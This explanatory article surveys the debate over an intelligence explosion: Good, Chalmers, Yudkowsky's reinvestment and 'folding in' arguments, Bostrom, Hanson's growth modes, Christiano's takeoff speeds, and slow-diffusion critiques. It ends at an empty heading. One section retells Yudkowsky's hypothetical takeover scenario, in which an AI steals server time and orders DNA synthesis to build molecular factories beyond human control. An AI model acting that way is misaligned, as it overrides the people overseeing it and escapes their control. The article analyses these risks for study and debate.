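# The intelligence explosion: whether an AI that reinvests its gains in hardware and software can outgrow humans

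## What an intelligence explosion would be

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) contributes so much to AI research that its capability grows far faster than human researchers could make it grow. The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do the same. Good held that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

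I. J. Good had already predicted an "explosion" of this kind in a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. His 1965 paper added his best-known line, that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention humanity need ever make. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes a proviso that some later quotations omit, that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

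### The premise Good left out

Good's conclusion does not follow from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine alone. A machine that surpasses people at design will build a better machine than people would have built, but each improvement may be smaller than the last. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) called the missing premise the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He thought it the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising place to challenge it. Intelligence might have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Returns might also diminish. If one generation gained 10%, the next 5%, the one after 2.5%, and so on, the machines would never become more than about 21% more intelligent than they were at the start.

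Good's argument can work with a weaker premise than the full proportionality thesis. Chalmers pointed out that proportionality need hold only for some class of systems and for a limited number of generations, as long as the steps add up to an intelligence far beyond ours. The argument also does not require intelligence to be a single quantity. It could use programming ability instead, if better programmers can build still better programmers and if the abilities people care about improve as programming ability does.

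In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his article. He called the proportionality thesis the key issue and regretted that none of the commentators had focused on it. He also passed on a parody suggested by a teacher in one of his audiences. It defines a superteacher as someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is part of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would unquestionably follow. The parody matches Good's wording almost step for step, but its conclusion is hard to believe. Chalmers suggested this is because a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and because the capacity of the human brain may cap the gains. A defender of Good can reply that designing AI differs from teaching in both respects, but the argument then depends entirely on that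 difference.

Economists have since made the same point using growth models. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote Good's "unquestionably" and object that even full automation of AI research may not lead to an explosion if ideas become harder to find or a scarce input limits progress.

### Returns on reinvestment, and a nuclear reactor

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, recast the intelligence explosion as a problem of investment. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asked how much more cognitive ability a system gains when it uses the ability it has to improve cognition, whether through more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. He called these gains the returns on cognitive reinvestment, and introduced the question with the example of the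 first nuclear reactor that humans built.

On 2 December 1942, at the University of Chicago, Enrico Fermi's team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite bricks, a few inches at a time. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. Whether the reaction kept growing depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. While k stayed below 1, the neutron level rose after each pull and then settled. The last pull raised k to 1.0006, and the level then doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the pile down 28 minutes later. By then the level had grown roughly 16,000-fold.

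The neutron level in Fermi's pile took as long as two minutes to double because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the further breakdown of fission products. Without these delayed neutrons k was only 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction, so growth had to wait for them. At a gain of 0.06% per round, doubling takes about 1,150 rounds, and a round in Fermi's pile lasted a tenth of a second on average. If k had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the ones that fission releases at once, a round would have lasted less than a ten-thousandth of a second. The level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the growth that took Fermi 28 minutes would have taken about a second and a half.

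Yudkowsky used the same letter for AI, where k is the amount of new improvement that each unit of improvement produces. The process sustains itself if, and only if, k exceeds 1. How fast it then grows depends on both k and the time each round takes.

The reactor is not evidence about minds. Yudkowsky noted that uranium atoms are not intelligent and said he was not arguing by analogy. Fermi understood neutrons and uranium well enough to calculate beforehand that the reactor would go critical between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody understood as well how hard it is to improve a cognitive algorithm.

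*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) presents a mathematical model of AI research as one system that includes its human researchers. The model compares how much an improvement boosts later research with how quickly further progress becomes harder. When the ratio of the first to the second exceeds 1, small gains amplify from one development cycle to the next. In the simplest version of the model, extra money, staff or chips speed up progress without changing the ratio. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that the system is amplifying its own gains, and a system that has only just crossed the threshold may look no different from before.

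Yudkowsky distinguished three outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1, and the gains from AI's work on itself shrink each round and soon amount to little. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, and AI gradually raises the growth rate of a world economy in which no single system contributes more than a small share. In an "intelligence explosion", k is far above 1 and rounds are short, so one system improves its software or acquires more hardware so quickly that its growth far exceeds human rates. He warned that these outcomes are points on a spectrum, and that the spectrum combines several independent questions into one number.

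### Chips, algorithms and the two loops

AI developers can improve their systems by adding compute or by using it better. Compute is computing power, measured in operations or chips. Algorithmic efficiency, which economists call A, is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, so it doubles when a developer needs half as much. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means A doubled about every nine months.

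Software and hardware improvements can each feed back on themselves. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, data and code, and the improved AI looks for further improvements using the same stock of chips. In the hardware loop, AI designs better chips or earns the money to buy more of them, and the added compute runs more AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on an explosion driven by software alone, because a developer can use improved software for research almost at once, while new hardware typically requires years of manufacturing and construction.

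The software loop looks powerful in theory because a developer can copy software. The amount of AI labour available for research is roughly the compute devoted to it multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses that compute. If a discovery halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. Frontier companies employ thousands of human researchers today. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI reaches expert level in this work, if it needs about as much compute to run as present systems, a single leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Discoveries would not necessarily speed up in proportion to the size of this workforce.

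Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, observes that a model in which only efficiency grows describes a "labour explosion", with ever more researchers of the same quality. He regards such models as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent, but he adds that they do not model an explosion of intelligence.

### Steady doubling and shrinking doubling times

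Growth is exponential when the doubling time stays constant. A quantity that doubles every two years grows fourfold in four years and 32-fold in ten. The curve gets steeper, but each doubling still takes two years. Growth is faster than exponential when the doubling time shrinks.

An old argument about processor speed shows how each doubling could take less time than the last. Chalmers traces it to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and quotes Yudkowsky's 1996 version. Suppose that chip designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that the designers are AIs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so they finish the next two years' worth of work in one. The following doublings take six months, three months and six weeks. Speed has risen 32-fold in less than four years, and on paper infinitely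 many more doublings follow before the end of the fourth year. Chalmers called this a speed explosion and distinguished it from an intelligence explosion, because faster machines are not necessarily more intelligent. He also noted that the laws of physics would stop the series at some point.

The same contrast takes one line of mathematics. Let capability A grow at the rate

dA/dt = c · A^p,

where c is a constant and the exponent p expresses how strongly present capability feeds further growth. With p equal to 1, growth is exponential. With p below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. With p above 1, each takes less time, and with p equal to 2 the doubling time halves at every step, as it does for Solomonoff's chip designers. Every value of p above 1 sends A to infinity at a definite date, but Ord shows that this is a quirk of the formula. Doublings that took 24, 12, 8 and then 6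 months, with the nth taking 24/n, would outrun any exponential and still never reach infinity.

All such claims depend on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers conceded that if the explosion argument succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it, perhaps a logarithmic one. A quantity that doubles every year, for example, rises by the same amount each year on a logarithmic scale. Algorithmic efficiency does have a natural unit, the compute saved, which is one reason economists prefer to model it.

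### Rival definitions, and why speed matters

An intelligence explosion is a narrower idea than a general acceleration of the economy. Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which computers running emulations of human brains substitute freely for skilled workers and the world economy doubles in a matter of months. The model describes an economic boom but not the process Good had in mind, because nothing in it is smarter than an existing human or invents a smarter successor.

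Recursive self-improvement is a broader term than intelligence explosion, covering any case in which AI helps develop better AI, which then helps more. Ord applies it even when humans still do nearly all the work, and even when the gains only speed up progress by some multiple or quickly die out.

Current authors disagree about what counts as an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues define it as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, and use "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. A burst that packed ten years of progress into six months and then levelled off would meet the first definition but not the second. The stricter definition describes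 a property of equations, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. People who use such equations typically expect them to fit part of the path and then stop fitting. The looser definition is closer to what Good described and to what worries governments.

Chan and colleagues argue that if several years of AI progress arrived within months, the dangers of advanced AI would arrive early too, and society would have less time to avoid them or adapt. AI might also speed up defences, which could keep up in a largely digital field such as cybersecurity. They might not keep up in other fields. For example, people must manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient, while a virus spreads by itself. Human oversight would weaken at the same time, because people who take less part in the research lose both the chance to notice faults and the expertise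 to correct them. A flawed system could then pass its flaws on to its successors. Chan and colleagues also worry that the checks that states, companies and branches of government place on one another could fail, because they work only while no party can vastly out-think the rest. A state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and rivals who saw this coming would have a reason to act first.

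## The argument that AI would explode past human growth rates

Yudkowsky developed his case for a fast intelligence explosion in debates with the economist Robin Hanson, on a blog in late 2008 and in person in 2011. They argued about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, an event they nicknamed "foom". In 2013, Yudkowsky announced *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* as the compact and "hopefully more coherent" successor to that debate.

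The argument compares two ways of compounding. People have reinvested their discoveries in farms, tools, schools and laboratories, but not in the design of the human brain. An AI could reinvest in its own design as well. The argument has four premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence without exponentially growing effort. As evidence, Yudkowsky pointed out that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from the earlier hominid *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. This premise is empirical. It would be false if each further gain in hominid cognition had cost evolution several times as much selection as the last.
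2. Agriculture, science and computing paid compound returns while the human brain stayed much as it was. People could not spend the proceeds on larger brains, faster neurons or better low-level neural algorithms. This too is an empirical claim. It would be false if human brains had changed substantially over the same period, or if writing, schooling and computers already count as reinvestment in thinking.
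3. An AI can reinvest in size, speed and algorithms alike. Programmers can already copy software, edit it and run it on more machines, so this premise is partly empirical. That an AI would find changes worth making is an inference, and it would be false if an AI able to rewrite itself found only trivial gains.
4. An AI can reinvest quickly, because making better use of existing processors, or renting more of them, requires no new chip factory. This is an inference. It would be false if the valuable improvements depended on new chips or on slow experiments in the physical world.

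Yudkowsky concluded that an AI's growth curve should lie sharply above the human one.

The conclusion does not follow from the four premises alone. What held for evolution must also hold for engineering, which Yudkowsky defended by arguing that engineers, unlike natural selection, can plan ahead. The gains must also be large and continue. An AI that doubled its ability in a week and then stopped would satisfy all four premises without causing an explosion. His longer version of the argument therefore assumes that an AI can make major gains by doing better computer science than its inventors, and that it can keep reinvesting them until it has a huge advantage over people.

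### Folding in

Yudkowsky used the phrase "folding in" for his argument from the evolutionary record to self-improving AI. It starts with a curve relating the total optimisation effort put into a mind's design to the mind's intelligence. Natural selection pushed hominids along this curve from outside, at a roughly steady rate. Smarter hominids did not make natural selection more effective, and *Homo erectus* never applied its intelligence to its own DNA. If a self-improving AI faces the same curve, its current intelligence determines how fast it climbs, so each gain brings the next one sooner, even if the next one is no easier to find.

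Yudkowsky wrote no equation for this step, but a simple one shows how much folding in can achieve. Let C be the cumulative effort and I the intelligence it yields, with I = C^m. If m is 1, intelligence rises in proportion to effort. If m is above 1, each unit of effort yields more than the last, and if m is below 1, it yields less. An outside process adds effort at a constant rate. A self-improver adds effort at a rate proportional to its own intelligence, so that, in suitable units,

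dC/dt = I = C^m.

The table shows how intelligence then grows over time t. The last row uses a logarithm instead of a power to represent returns that diminish very steeply.

| Return on cumulative effort | Constant push from outside | Push set by the system's own intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| I = C² | grows as t² | reaches infinity at a definite date |
| I = C | grows in a straight line | grows exponentially |
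| I = √C | grows as √t | grows in a straight line |
| I = log C | grows as log t | grows barely faster than log t |

Folding in speeds up growth in every row, but it makes growth faster than exponential only when m is above 1. Yudkowsky read the hominid record as showing linear or moderately superlinear returns, which puts m at 1 or somewhat higher. He also granted that strictly linear returns would fit the record if selection for intelligence had intensified over time. With linear returns, a self-improving AI would grow exponentially, as the world economy does, and would pull far ahead of people only if its doubling time were much shorter than theirs. The argument would then depend on how quickly an AI can complete a round of improvement.

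### Bottleneck or breakthrough

Yudkowsky used folding in to predict that a self-improving mind without outside help will either stall or take off. Evolution spent hundreds of millions of years on brains before hominids appeared. A mind that cannot add anything significant to that work will make almost no progress on itself, while one that can will become better at adding more. Minds in between would improve slowly but steadily, but Yudkowsky expected this range to be narrow and any mind in it to be moving towards the fast side. He said in 2013 that every existing AI was on the stalled side.

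Linear returns do not imply such a sharp divide. With m equal to 1, a weak system improves at the same percentage rate as a strong one. With m equal to 2, a system with a hundredth of another's intelligence takes ten times as long to double. The divide would also appear if self-improvement required a minimum level of competence. Yudkowsky gave the example of mice, which would do hardly better than chance at modifying mice. In that case, human scientists would have to supply the improvements until the AI could do real computer science.

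The prediction is about AI that improves "without outside help," so steady progress by people and AI working together is compatible with it. The prediction will remain largely untested until AI can keep improving without human researchers.

Yudkowsky thought that Good's ultraintelligent machine was far more than an explosion would need, because natural selection produced human intelligence with no foresight. As an upper bound he proposed an AI equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann, studying computer science more deeply and along more parallel lines than any earlier designer. If that AI could not build something better than itself, people could not either. The other extreme was an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run more efficiently, because running one repeatedly on its own code has never started an explosion. His median estimate lay between the two, which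 he said rested mostly on ignorance.

Extra hardware alone might push a system past the threshold, since the same algorithmic improvement is worth more on a larger machine. Yudkowsky compared this to a company that pays $1 million for an innovation that improves all its processes by 1%, which is a terrible purchase for a $10 million company but an excellent one for a $1 billion company. He saw almost no way to estimate how likely hardware alone was to push an AI past the threshold.

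### Why short cycles win

A footnote in Yudkowsky's report explains why he expected an AI to rewrite its code before it built chip factories. An investment that returns 100-fold in a year sounds far better than one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour. But if the investor can put the proceeds back in every hour, the second investment compounds 8,760 times in a year:

1.001^8760 ≈ 6,300.

At this rate the investment doubles about every 29 days and grows more than 100-fold in a little over six months. A rational AI would therefore look first for improvements to its code, then for processor time to buy, and only much later for new chips. This is also why Yudkowsky did not rely on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

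The hourly investment comes out ahead only if its returns last long enough. After three months it has grown about ninefold, so if the AI then ran out of improvements to its code, the 100-fold investment would have been the better choice over the year. Yudkowsky accepted that changes to the code would eventually hit a ceiling. His argument requires the ceiling to be high enough that the AI can open up other ways to grow by the time it gets there.

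### Room above the human level

Yudkowsky expected most of the gains to come from better algorithms. He had proposed a version of the speed explosion in 1996, but by 2013 he thought that extra speed would matter less than better thinking. He observed that the dominant species on Earth does not have the fastest neurons, and that astronomers who thought twice as fast might not make discoveries any faster, because they would still have to wait for telescope time.

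If algorithms matter most, the argument depends on how far AI algorithms can surpass human ones. Yudkowsky argued that the human mind is far from an optimal design. Most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. Even with about 100 trillion synapses, people often fail the Wason selection task, a short logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. People play chess with visual systems that evolved to spot predators, and they write software with brains adapted mainly to outwitting other people. A computer can run a billion steps in sequence without an error. Yudkowsky admitted that no single study establishes how badly designed the mind is, and that his impression came from long acquaintance with cognitive psychology.

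Yudkowsky made a similar case about humanity as a whole. Multiplying seven billion people by their neurons, synapses and firing rates gives about 10^26 operations per second, but he argued that humanity applies far less than this to the problems that matter. Most people are not scientists, scientists do not work around the clock, newcomers spend years learning what others already know, and people cannot copy skills from one brain to another. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played chess online against a team of more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by majority vote with help from several strong young players. About 5,000 people voted on a typical move, and Kasparov won. Yudkowsky took the game as a sign of how poorly human brains combine, but he later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's forum, which substantially weakens the evidence. He suspected that a moderately well-funded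 project could buy as much effective computing power as humanity applies to the problems that matter.

These observations make it likely that better minds than ours are possible, but they are weaker evidence about how hard such minds are to find. Pocket calculators have long been better than people at multiplication, but that has not made them any better at designing calculators. Yudkowsky answered that nobody has given a reason why building minds should get steeply harder just beyond the human level. This makes a sharp barrier at exactly that level implausible, but the difficulty could still rise gradually, which might be enough to keep each round of improvement smaller than the last.

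### The 2013 scenario

Yudkowsky illustrated the argument with a story, but warned that any such story adds many assumptions. In the story, a hedge fund, a university, Google or a government builds an AI that begins a chain of self-improvements that does not level off. A research breakthrough might start the chain, or someone might run an existing design on far more computing power than before. The AI rewrites its software and buys or steals time on other people's servers. Yudkowsky left open whether this phase would last years or seconds.

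In the story, the quick improvements run out only after the AI can predict how a protein folds from its chemical sequence, a problem that specialised AI programs have since largely solved. It then emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some of them within 72 hours. It uses these proteins to build molecular factories, which build faster processors and other advanced equipment. Predicting protein structure thus lets the AI turn its thinking into physical power, and it no longer has to wait for human industry. Yudkowsky offered this route as an example and allowed that the AI might find a better one.

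Readers objected to this step as soon as the report appeared. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's *New report*, one commenter noted that protein folding is apparently NP-complete, which means nobody knows an algorithm that solves it quickly in every case. Others answered that cells fold proteins all the time, and that a designer can avoid the hard cases. An AI, like evolution, would need only a workable design. This reply answers the mathematical objection but not the practical one that an AI would still have to get from predicted proteins to working factories, which the story covers in a sentence.

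Another commenter asked whether people would keep dominating AI research until an AI surpassed the most capable group of humans, not just the most capable individual. If so, takeoff would begin later than a comparison with single researchers suggests. The delay depends on how well groups combine their abilities, which is why Kasparov's game mattered to Yudkowsky's case.

### Bostrom's formula and later versions

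The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument a more general form in chapter 4 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, sets out his equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. While people do the work, optimisation power depends mainly on their numbers and budgets. Once the system drives most of its own improvement, optimisation power rises with its intelligence, so its gains feed back into further improvement. If optimisation power is proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls instead, growth is faster than exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects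 cancel and the system improves by the same amount each year.

Bostrom called the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence a slow takeoff if it lasted decades or centuries, a moderate one if it lasted months or years, and a fast one if it lasted minutes to days. Part of his case for faster takeoffs was that recalcitrance might be low near the human level, since an AI that had just reached it could read the internet at great speed or expand onto cheap hardware. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* objected that developers would already have used such easy gains to get the AI to human level. Language model developers have since done this with internet text, training on vast amounts of it from the start. A more general complaint in the same discussion was that optimisation power grows in many projects without any of them coming to rival the rest of the world. Bostrom had not estimated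 how much it would grow in an AI project, or when the AI would begin to drive most of its own progress.

Yudkowsky has kept the argument but changed its place in his wider case about AI. In 2021 he and the AI researcher Paul Christiano debated *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano's essay arguing for a more gradual transition. Yudkowsky then restated his view with Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the book's online supplement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, brings back the nuclear chain reaction and the comparison with chimpanzees. It presents AI that builds smarter AI as one of several possible threshold effects, in which a small change in a system's parts produces a large change in what it can do. Better long-term memory might produce another.

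The supplement also gives more weight to brain size than Yudkowsky did in 2013, when he held that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees was almost certainly algorithmic. It describes the human brain as a larger, slightly upgraded chimpanzee brain, and suggests that a model three or four times bigger than today's might cross a threshold, though it adds that an entirely new architecture might be needed instead. OpenAI's language models grew about a thousandfold in four years, according to the supplement's own figures, which include an unofficial estimate for GPT-4. Fourfold increases are therefore routine in AI, and several have already happened without setting off a takeoff.

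The argument's purpose has changed the most. In 2013 Yudkowsky used the speed of an intelligence explosion to argue that people could not count on restraining an AI once it began improving itself, and that the preferences of the first such AI might settle humanity's future. MIRI now calls very fast self-improvement "decently likely" but says the book's warning does not depend on it, because AI that surpassed people slowly would be just as dangerous. Speed is still a reason to act early, since AI might go quickly from slightly better than people at everything to far beyond them.

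## The argument for fast but steady growth shared across the economy

AI could take over most mental work and speed up growth enormously without any single system outgrowing the rest of the world. Robin Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky in 2008 and 2011, is the best-known defender of this view. Yudkowsky's 2013 summary of the case starts from the world economy's roughly exponential growth over recent decades, which suggests a k only slightly above 1. It adds that seven billion people contribute to that growth, so one human-level AI would supply only a tiny fraction of the progress in computer science, including progress on itself. Yudkowsky attributed this "rough view" to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed that the summary was fair. Hanson's own writings rely less on recent growth figures than on where innovations come from and on two much older changes in the growth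 rate.

### Thousands of small insights

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. It owns a set of tools that help improve one another, and it plans to keep improving them in private until it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.

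Hanson's explanation for Engelbart's failure, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), was that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because his team's output fed back too weakly into its ability to invent. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and he took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10%.

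In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson applied the same reasoning to the whole economy. A tractor has thousands of parts, so even a spectacular improvement to one part makes the tractor only a little better. The world economy has more interacting parts than anything else people have made, so it should improve most smoothly of all. Hanson observed that no single technology had much visible effect on world output between 1950 and 2003, even though computers spread during those years.

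The 2011 debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital was about whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists did. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Hanson said this probably meant little, since contrarians usually win such debates. He thought the main question was how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. A team that found a powerful enough insight could build an AI that found the next one before everybody else combined could. Hanson expected such insights to be very rare, because older AI researchers saw mostly rearrangements of old ideas, and because most successes had come when cheaper hardware let people apply old methods more vigorously.

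The development of language models has since supported part of Hanson's argument. Developers made large gains by training similar designs on more text with more compute, which fits his emphasis on content and hardware. But the resulting systems are general, and only a few companies can afford to train the largest ones, so ownership can be concentrated even if progress comes from small insights.

Hanson extended the argument in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), which compares the one-team scenario to a comic-book villain's plot and lists fifteen reasons to doubt it, among them that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. Luke Muehlhauser's *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016) reproduces the passage. A reader complained that the works Hanson cited did not support such strong statements, and Muehlhauser agreed. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson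 put the probability of a fuller version of the scenario, in which the AI's goals also change radically, at much less than 1%. He reasoned that very lumpy advances, broadly useful advances and powerful advances kept secret for long are each rare, so advances with all three properties must be rarer still. This argument is weaker if the properties tend to occur together. For example, a large advance in general reasoning would be broadly useful, and its owner would have a strong motive to hide it.

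### Growth modes

Hanson expected growth to become far faster all the same. For *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he took estimates of world output from two million years ago to the present, 54 data points in all, and fitted a series of exponential curves to them. Each curve is a "growth mode" with its own constant doubling time. To join an old mode x to a new mode y, he used the formula

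C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a),

where a higher value of a makes the switch more sudden. The fit gave a = 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which worked alongside farming and displaced it slowly. His preferred version has three modes. It compares the first with the growth of the largest animal brains, which had doubled about every 34 million years.

| Mode | Doubling time of world output | Speed-up over what came before |
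|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140-fold |

If the next mode speeds growth up by as much as one of these three did, a doubling time of 6.3 years would fall to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. A variant that adds four exponentials together gives a range from about 18 days to four years. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), an early announcement of the work, Hanson gave a range of one month to four years, though Yudkowsky later credited him with "between a month and a year". By 2008 Hanson was giving a range of a week to a month. His method thus supports a wide range of doubling times, all shorter than today's.

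World output has not doubled every 6.3 years since the paper appeared. Hanson's explanation was that the industrial mode was still replacing the older one and would contribute more than half only from 2020. At that halfway point, his formula implies that output doubles about every 12.5 years, growing nearly 6% a year. Actual growth in the surrounding decades was between 3 and 4%. The simpler variant did better in an earlier check, which used only data up to 1900. It predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and output actually grew 37-fold.

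The larger weakness is that the method extrapolates from two economic transitions and one biological comparison. Hanson wrote in the abstract of a later version of the paper that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century. There may also be no separate modes. Holden Karnofsky notes in *A note on historical economic growth* that the fast growth of the past two centuries could instead come from continuous acceleration. Hanson tested a curve of that kind and found that it fit much worse than separate modes, with an average error of 10% compared with less than 2%, but it also has far fewer numbers to adjust.

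Hanson expected the next jump to come from engineers copying human brains into computers. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so human time is the scarcest input in the economy, and the copies would remove that shortage. Building the first such machine might cost many billions of dollars, but its first copy might cost only millions and the millionth perhaps thousands or less. Factories could produce such workers faster than families can raise children, and the cost of each worker would fall as quickly as the cost of computing. Hanson's forecast therefore fits a k slightly above 1, with growth coming from more workers and cheaper computers across the whole economy, not from smarter machines.

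### The dispute over reference classes

Yudkowsky objected that when people forecast from similar past events, their choice of which events count as similar determines the answer. Hanson grouped self-improving AI with farming and industry, while Yudkowsky would compare it only with the origin of life, which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from earlier events. There is also no historical case in which the inventors themselves became smarter by design. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson would predict the same one-month doubling time whether the next great innovation was a superintelligent AI or a series of drugs that each added five IQ points. For the drugs, Yudkowsky could believe in a doubling time of about seven years.

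Hanson replied that his estimate was an average over the possible next innovations, and that he did not claim they would all have the same effect. He added that thousands of researchers had tested the concepts of growth economics over decades, while Yudkowsky had worked out his concepts on his own. Hanson then tried to test Yudkowsky's view that changes to the process of innovation itself matter most. If that were true, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, but in Hanson's data the three speed-ups are similar in size. Writing should also have helped to cause the rise of farming, but few early farmers could write, and what people wrote did little for agriculture.

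Yudkowsky answered that population and output are poor measures of how quickly a process finds improvements. For example, a new kind of wolf that hunted 20% better but needed 10% more energy would replace the old kind, yet the number of wolves would fall. This answer protects his theory from Hanson's test, but it also leaves little historical data to test the theory against, as Hanson complained. Hanson himself gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that his own pattern would not continue.

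### A slightly worse version comes first

Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argues for gradual change without relying on growth modes. Many people are trying to build powerful AI. For almost any system they might build, a slightly worse version is easier to make and nearly as useful, so somebody will probably build the worse version first. Similarly, AIs that are mediocre at improving AI should come before one that is excellent at it, and they will already have sped up AI research by the time the excellent one arrives.

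Christiano turned this into a prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, which he called a slow takeoff. Growth would then pass through about 19% a year on its way to 100%. A slow takeoff would still be drastic, and it would bring large economic effects sooner than a sudden one, because useful AI would spread before the most powerful AI exists. Christiano also preferred to think of growth as accelerating continuously. In *Hyperbolic growth*, he suggests predicting when an ambitious technology will arrive by counting doublings of the world economy, since more now happens in a decade than once happened in a millennium.

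The argument fails for technologies whose slightly worse versions are nearly worthless, such as a bomb with just too little uranium to reach critical mass. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology for lessons about AI, looked for such cases in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). They examined 37 technological trends and measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Ten events, including the first atomic bombs, the steamship Great Eastern and the George Washington Bridge, clearly brought more than a century of progress at once on at least one measure. These cases show that large jumps happen, but not how common they are in technology generally, because the researchers looked partly where people expected to find them. Several of the ten also concern a single quantity, such as the length of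 a bridge, and so provide little evidence about a sudden gain across all mental tasks.

When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the essay in 2021, Yudkowsky doubted that the economy would give any such warning. He thought regulation and slow institutions could keep AI from contributing much to output until it was already powerful enough to get around them. The two struggled to find a near-term event on which their predictions differed sharply, but both forecast whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, by 2025. Christiano settled on 8%, and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported reaching that standard in July 2025. This counts modestly in Yudkowsky's favour, but both men had thought it unlikely, and fast progress in mathematics is compatible with either view of how takeoff ends.

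### Slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect much slower change, with even very capable AI taking decades to transform the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and spreading those products through the economy. The last step depends on how fast people, organisations and laws change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but this use amounted to at most 3.5% of working hours.

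Slow diffusion does much less to restrain the software loop. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends, without waiting for hospitals or courts to adopt it. Capability might rise quickly inside a few laboratories while the rest of the economy looked almost normal, as Yudkowsky predicted in 2021. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence therefore bears mainly on how soon AI changes ordinary life. Slow diffusion would limit the loop only if AI research depended on money or experience that comes from wide adoption.

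### One project or the whole economy

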